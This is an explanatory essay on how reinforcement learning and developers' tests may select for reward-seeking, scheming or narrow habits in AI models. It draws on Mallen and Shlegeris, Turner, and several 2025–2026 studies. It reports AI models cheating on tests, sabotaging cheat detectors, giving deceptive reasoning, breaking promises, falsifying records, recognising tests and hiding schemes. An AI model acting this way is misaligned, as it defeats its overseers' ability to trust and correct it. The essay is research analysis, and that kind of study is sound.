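Rarity affects natural selection and training differently. When the invented company copied its surviving AIs, the ratio of resisters to the rest grew by the same factor every month, however rare the resisters were. In the training example, the average change in θ is 0.5 × p × (1 − p), so a rare behaviour gains slowly because the model seldom tries it, and a model that never cheated would never learn to cheat. If every update equalled the average one, cheating would become the usual behaviour after about 27 updates from a start of 10 per cent, about 220 from 1 per cent and about 2,000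 from 0.1 per cent.

### Influence through deployment

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, uses this process to make predictions. A cognitive pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that increases its influence. Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects to work out which patterns will do so.

Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent whose actions affect how many tests pass and how highly a reward model (a second AI that rates outputs) scores the work. The reward is the sum of these two numbers. A higher reward gives the patterns behind the actions more influence in the finished model. They call this influence through deployment, and it has effects of its own, such as long-term power over what happens in the world.

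We can place a possible motive on the diagram and ask whether an AI that pursued it would increase its own influence. A "motive" here is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result, even one as trivial as closing every bracket in a piece of code. Suppose an AI wants the reward recorded in a log file to be high. If the only way to raise that number is to pass tests, training will strengthen the motive. If the AI learns to edit the log file, the recorded number goes up but the reward that drives the updates doesn't, and the motive loses its advantage. So a motive's fitness can depend on what the AI is able to do.

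### Three motives with the same score

A hypothetical scoring system shows why the result of training can be hard to predict. A task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and passes only if the answer is wrong. A reward model then gives up to five points, and it scores a confident report higher than an honest admission of doubt.

| What the AI pursues | Tests passed | Rating | Reward | What it might do after training |
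|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intended | 9 | 3 | 12 | What they intended |
| Reward | 10 | 5 | 15 | Whatever it thinks a grader would score highly |
| Long-term power | 10 | 5 | 15 | Behave well until it can gain more by not doing so |
| A mixture of narrow aims, such as passing every test and sounding confident | 10 | 5 | 15 | Depends on which aims the situation triggers |

The AI that pursues reward is one kind of fitness-seeker, Mallen's term for an AI that wants influence through deployment, or something that closely causes it, as an end in itself. The AI that pursues long-term power is a schemer, which seeks influence as a means to something else it wants. Mallen and Shlegeris call the mixture a kludge.

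Training can't separate these three by their scores, just as competition couldn't separate Winter's two firms until the government introduced a tax. Developers can sometimes separate them by changing the situation. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an AI that wants to keep its influence turns it down.

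The intended motive scores lowest because the reward is flawed, but part of it may survive in a distorted form. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers a future AI whose written rules tell it always to be honest. If it scores better when it treats misleading but technically true statements as honest, training will favour this looser reading of the rule. The forecast covers six broad kinds of goal, including "other", and combinations of them. Almost any outcome would fit such a list, so the real prediction is in the probabilities Kokotajlo gives each kind.

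Mallen and Shlegeris give some reasons why training might not favour the three motives equally. A schemer may lose influence by trying to copy its weights to another computer, or by mistaking a trap for a real opportunity. A kludge does badly on a new kind of task if it has no narrow aim for it, whereas an AI that works out what would score well earns reward at once. But if developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, a kludge with one aim for each may do well enough.

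### What breaks the tie

When several motives are equally fit, the outcome depends on the prior, meaning how likely each one was before selection acted. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. A strong prior can also outweigh a disadvantage in fitness. If the intended motive starts out 100 times as likely as scheming, and selection favours scheming by 20 to one, the intended motive ends up five times as likely.

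Pretraining on human text is the best-understood source of priors, and it still shapes much of what current models do after reinforcement learning. Developers also describe the behaviour they want in documents and training examples, which may make the intended motive easy for a model to learn. A preference for simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming, because one general aim can replace hundreds of special rules. Scheming is less likely if training favours speed, since a schemer has to reason from its distant goal to its current task. A schemer that only ever needs to earn reward during training might lose the rest of its scheme through disuse and become a plain reward-seeker.

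These considerations conflict, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves.

The most disputed prior comes from counting possible goals, an argument the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed at length in a 2023 report on scheming. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, by behaving well in training and seeking power later, but only a few goals amount to wanting reward or wanting what the developers want. If training selects more or less at random among goals that score well, it will probably produce a schemer.

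Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs is shown 100 new pictures. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them, all compatible with perfect performance on the training pictures, and fewer than one in ten quadrillion of these gets at least 90 labels right. Someone who counted the possibilities would therefore expect the network to do little better than guess. Real networks often label nearly all the new pictures correctly, because training doesn't pick at random among the possibilities.

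This is a good objection to counting goals as if each were equally likely. A defender can reply that what matters is how much of the space of possible weights produces each kind of motive, and how easily training reaches it. That is right, but we can't find out either by counting goals, just as we couldn't learn what an agent would want by counting states in the power-seeking theorem. Belrose and Pope's argument doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, either. The new cat pictures that a network recognises resemble the ones it was trained on, and a schemer would also do well on new tasks that resembled its training. We need to know how a schemer would behave when the situation changed, and we can't infer that from a network's success at recognising cats.

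### Early luck

Selection can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs during training. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, simply because those behaviours never came up.

Training can also fail to reward good behaviour. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* discusses tasks in which no user is present, real or simulated. If a model gets stuck and stops to report the problem, nobody replies and it earns no reward, whereas a model that keeps trying sometimes succeeds. After enough of these tasks, the model may learn never to stop. This could help explain why some models avoid shutdown, without assuming that they want to survive.

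Small early differences can have large effects. In an extension of the coding example, the model starts out honest in 97 per cent of attempts, rewrites the tests in 2 per cent and copies out the expected answers in 1 per cent. Both cheats always earn the full reward. If each option has its own adjustable number and every update equals the average update, by the time honest attempts have fallen to 1 per cent, the model rewrites the tests in 97 per cent of attempts and copies the answers in only 2 per cent. The ratio between the two cheats has grown from two to one to about 50 to one. Under selection by copying, the ratio between two equally fit variants would have stayed at two to one.

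Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". An early penalty can also have a lasting effect. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, an AI that gets caught using a cheat a few times may give it up and never discover a subtler version that would have gone unnoticed. They accept that their diagram won't help much if training depends this heavily on its own history, because the diagram treats all of training as a single episode.

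### Selection by developers' tests

Developers' tests add another round of selection. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidate models are reward-seekers, 30 have the intended motive and 10 are schemers. A test catches 90 per cent of the reward-seekers but only 10 per cent of the schemers, and it passes every model with the intended motive. Of the 45 models left, 67 per cent have the intended motive, up from 30 per cent. But the share of schemers has also doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent.

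Mallen and Shlegeris describe a double bind for most unwanted motives, since what earns reward in training often fails inspection. A schemer has more incentive to pass inspection, because passing serves its goal of reaching deployment. It may still fail because it lacks the skill, or because developers can examine its internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour.

Testing can also become part of training. If developers keep changing the training until a model passes, they may end up teaching it to behave well in tests, or to recognise them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

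### Does a trained model want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training an AI on reward need not produce an AI that wants reward. Suppose a trainer rewards a litter-collecting robot by pressing a button. Each press strengthens the patterns that led to the tidying, but it doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot wasn't having any. The robot may later realize that if it pressed the button itself, it would turn into a robot that cared about buttons. If it cares about tidiness, it would then have a reason not to press the button.

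Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning ends in the behaviour that collects the most reward, but they assume that the learner explores every option thoroughly. Turner points out that a person who learned like that would eventually cross the world to take any sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner also answers the argument from selection by using Sober's distinction, though without naming it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

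Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods like the one in the example. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer gwern's objection that many other kinds of algorithm do aim at reward. *Reward is the optimization target* concerns another layer of selection, in which researchers favour learning methods that collect more reward. A participant in the discussion doubted that this pressure was strong enough to produce models that care about reward.

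The most important correction came from Turner, who had assumed in 2022 that a system would learn what reward was only after it had formed other motives. Language models have already read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning starts, so the updates can strengthen reasoning about reward from the beginning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task. Cheating on tests doesn't refute this prediction, because a model can cheat out of habit or because its goal is to make the tests pass.

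### Comparing training with evolution

Turner's argument relies partly on evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes without making people want to spread them. Pessimists about AI use the same example to argue that training won't give AIs the goals developers intend. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, makes good arguments for both sides. The pessimist points out that people care about their children, not their DNA, and would happily abandon DNA if something else suited their families better. He adds that even deliberate breeding goes wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less, and hens selected for laying more eggs than their neighbours became bullies.

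The optimist replies that these results surprise only people who haven't thought about what they are selecting for. Someone who watched early humans closely could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Evolution's feedback was also very sparse, because it depended only on which genes spread, while developers can supply billions of examples of exactly what they want.

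The comparison with human evolution shows that selecting for a result doesn't always produce a wish for that result. It can't show much more, because human intelligence evolved only once, and Elster's objection about the rise of capitalism applies here too. Training also gives more detailed feedback than evolution, which makes it easier to instil intended behaviour, at least where developers can judge that behaviour accurately. But reward-seeking is more likely in AI than the human case suggests, because early humans didn't know that genes existed and so couldn't have wanted to spread them, whereas a language model already contains information about reward before anyone rewards it.

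### From cheating to worse behaviour

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that training could strengthen much more than the behaviour it rewarded. They told a model about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through extra training on invented documents, and then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also showed two behaviours that nobody had rewarded. In 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, and its private reasoning was deceptive in about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals.

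The misbehaviour fell sharply when the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model cheated just as much and earned the same reward. So a rewarded action can strengthen different patterns depending on whether the model has reason to regard the action as forbidden, and someone who knew only the rewards would have missed this.

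Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute using models with publicly available weights. The models often learned to cheat, but their average scores across the tests for wider misbehaviour were only about 2 to 15 per cent. In the highest-scoring run, the model framed a colleague in 71 per cent of cases but interfered with a monitoring system in only 3 per cent. For two of the four models, training on the invented documents raised the score before reinforcement learning began. Researchers who measured only the final model might have attributed the whole increase to rewarded cheating.

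Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, find the cheats on their own. One cheat replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote something like "let's cheat" before cheating. Scores on Anthropic's tests for wider misbehaviour stayed close to zero, even when Yudelson and Ivanov told the models during training that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable, which they had thought might raise the scores.

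Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single cheat would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. They also expected the habit of cheating to carry over to new tasks more widely than it did. In a maze task, a model could have found and exploited the file that calculated its reward, but it rarely looked. They suspect that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward, though they admit that the training may have been too short or too focused on software.

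A reader of the study said that several earlier attempts to produce broader misbehaviour in this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published results reflect survivorship bias, and cheating leads to broader misbehaviour less reliably than they suggest.

### Measuring what models do for a grader

When a grader rewards the behaviour developers intended, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts the same as one that tries to follow the developers' intentions. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy was taught, for instance, that OpenAI's grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while the company's leadership wanted single ones. The other was taught the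 reverse. If each copy uses the quotation marks it believes the grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

Each document set had to include a rival authority. Otherwise a model might assume users wanted whatever the grader rewarded, and follow the grader to help them. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into the weights because a model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. They first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most comparisons, but did less well with the model trained to please users.

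They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They predicted that later versions would be more sensitive to the grader. Sensitivity did rise on average across 14 coding tests, while the balance between other pairs of authorities changed much less. The rise was clear on two of their four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

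They made a similar prediction about honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the job only by using it:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

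A third prediction was that models trained to cheat would respond more to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research supplied two such models, which Højmark's team had not helped to train. When the models made a simple choice between two ways of writing a list in code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

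These are some of the best results in the field, because each hypothesis could have failed and the method included comparisons that had nothing to do with the grader. But they come from short tasks and a single training run of a model that is now old. They also don't show why the models follow the grader. As Højmark and colleagues say, an AI would shift this way whether it wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The late version of o3 could therefore be a fitness-seeker or a schemer in Mallen's sense, or it could have picked up a narrow habit of thinking about graders in tasks that look like its training.

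*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that training on more varied tasks should make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model is learning a general habit of working out what will score well, and practising one task strengthens that habit by 1 unit on that task and by 0.1 units on every other. If the model practises each of ten tasks once, the habit gains 1.9 units on every task. With 100 tasks, it gains 10.9. A trick that works on only one task gains 1 unit however many tasks there are. The general habit must still earn more reward than the trick, or become able to, and the result depends on how much practice on one task strengthens the habit on others. Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned tricks from a fairly varied set of tasks, which counts slightly against the prediction, but nobody has yet tested it by varying only the number of tasks.

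### Models that recognise tests

The same training run of o3 shows why selection by developers' tests may become less reliable. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported that the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was facing such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, which did not include alignment tests. The model never wrote this on tests of ability. On both kinds of test, it reasoned more and more about graders and hidden checks, and on at least one task it did so without its reasoning getting longer.

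Later alignment training barely reduced reasoning about graders or oversight on an impossible coding task, from 62 to 58 per cent of attempts. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 55 to 3 per cent, and falsification fell from 95 to 1 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the second result means the model became honest or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

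Not all newer models continue the trend. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it was in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of the episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which is evidence that the representation had been helping it to score well.

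### After the weights stop changing

Reward acts on a model only during training, but an AI's motives may keep changing afterwards. In May 2026 Mallen said that the behavioural selection model had left out reflection, in which an AI thinks about its aims and revises them. He said reflection might be the main influence on what AIs want. He also expects culture to matter a great deal, as it does for people, whose ambitions owe much to ideas that spread long after the human brain evolved.

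AI culture could work through shared memory. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent read and add to the same set of notes. A note that leads its readers to repeat it will spread through the set, whether or not it helps them with their work, and it can change what all 1,000 copies do without changing their weights. Knowing the reward that shaped the model may not help much in predicting which notes will spread. Mallen doesn't think this process is very powerful yet, because current AIs tend to get off track over very long stretches of work, and their errors accumulate uncorrected.
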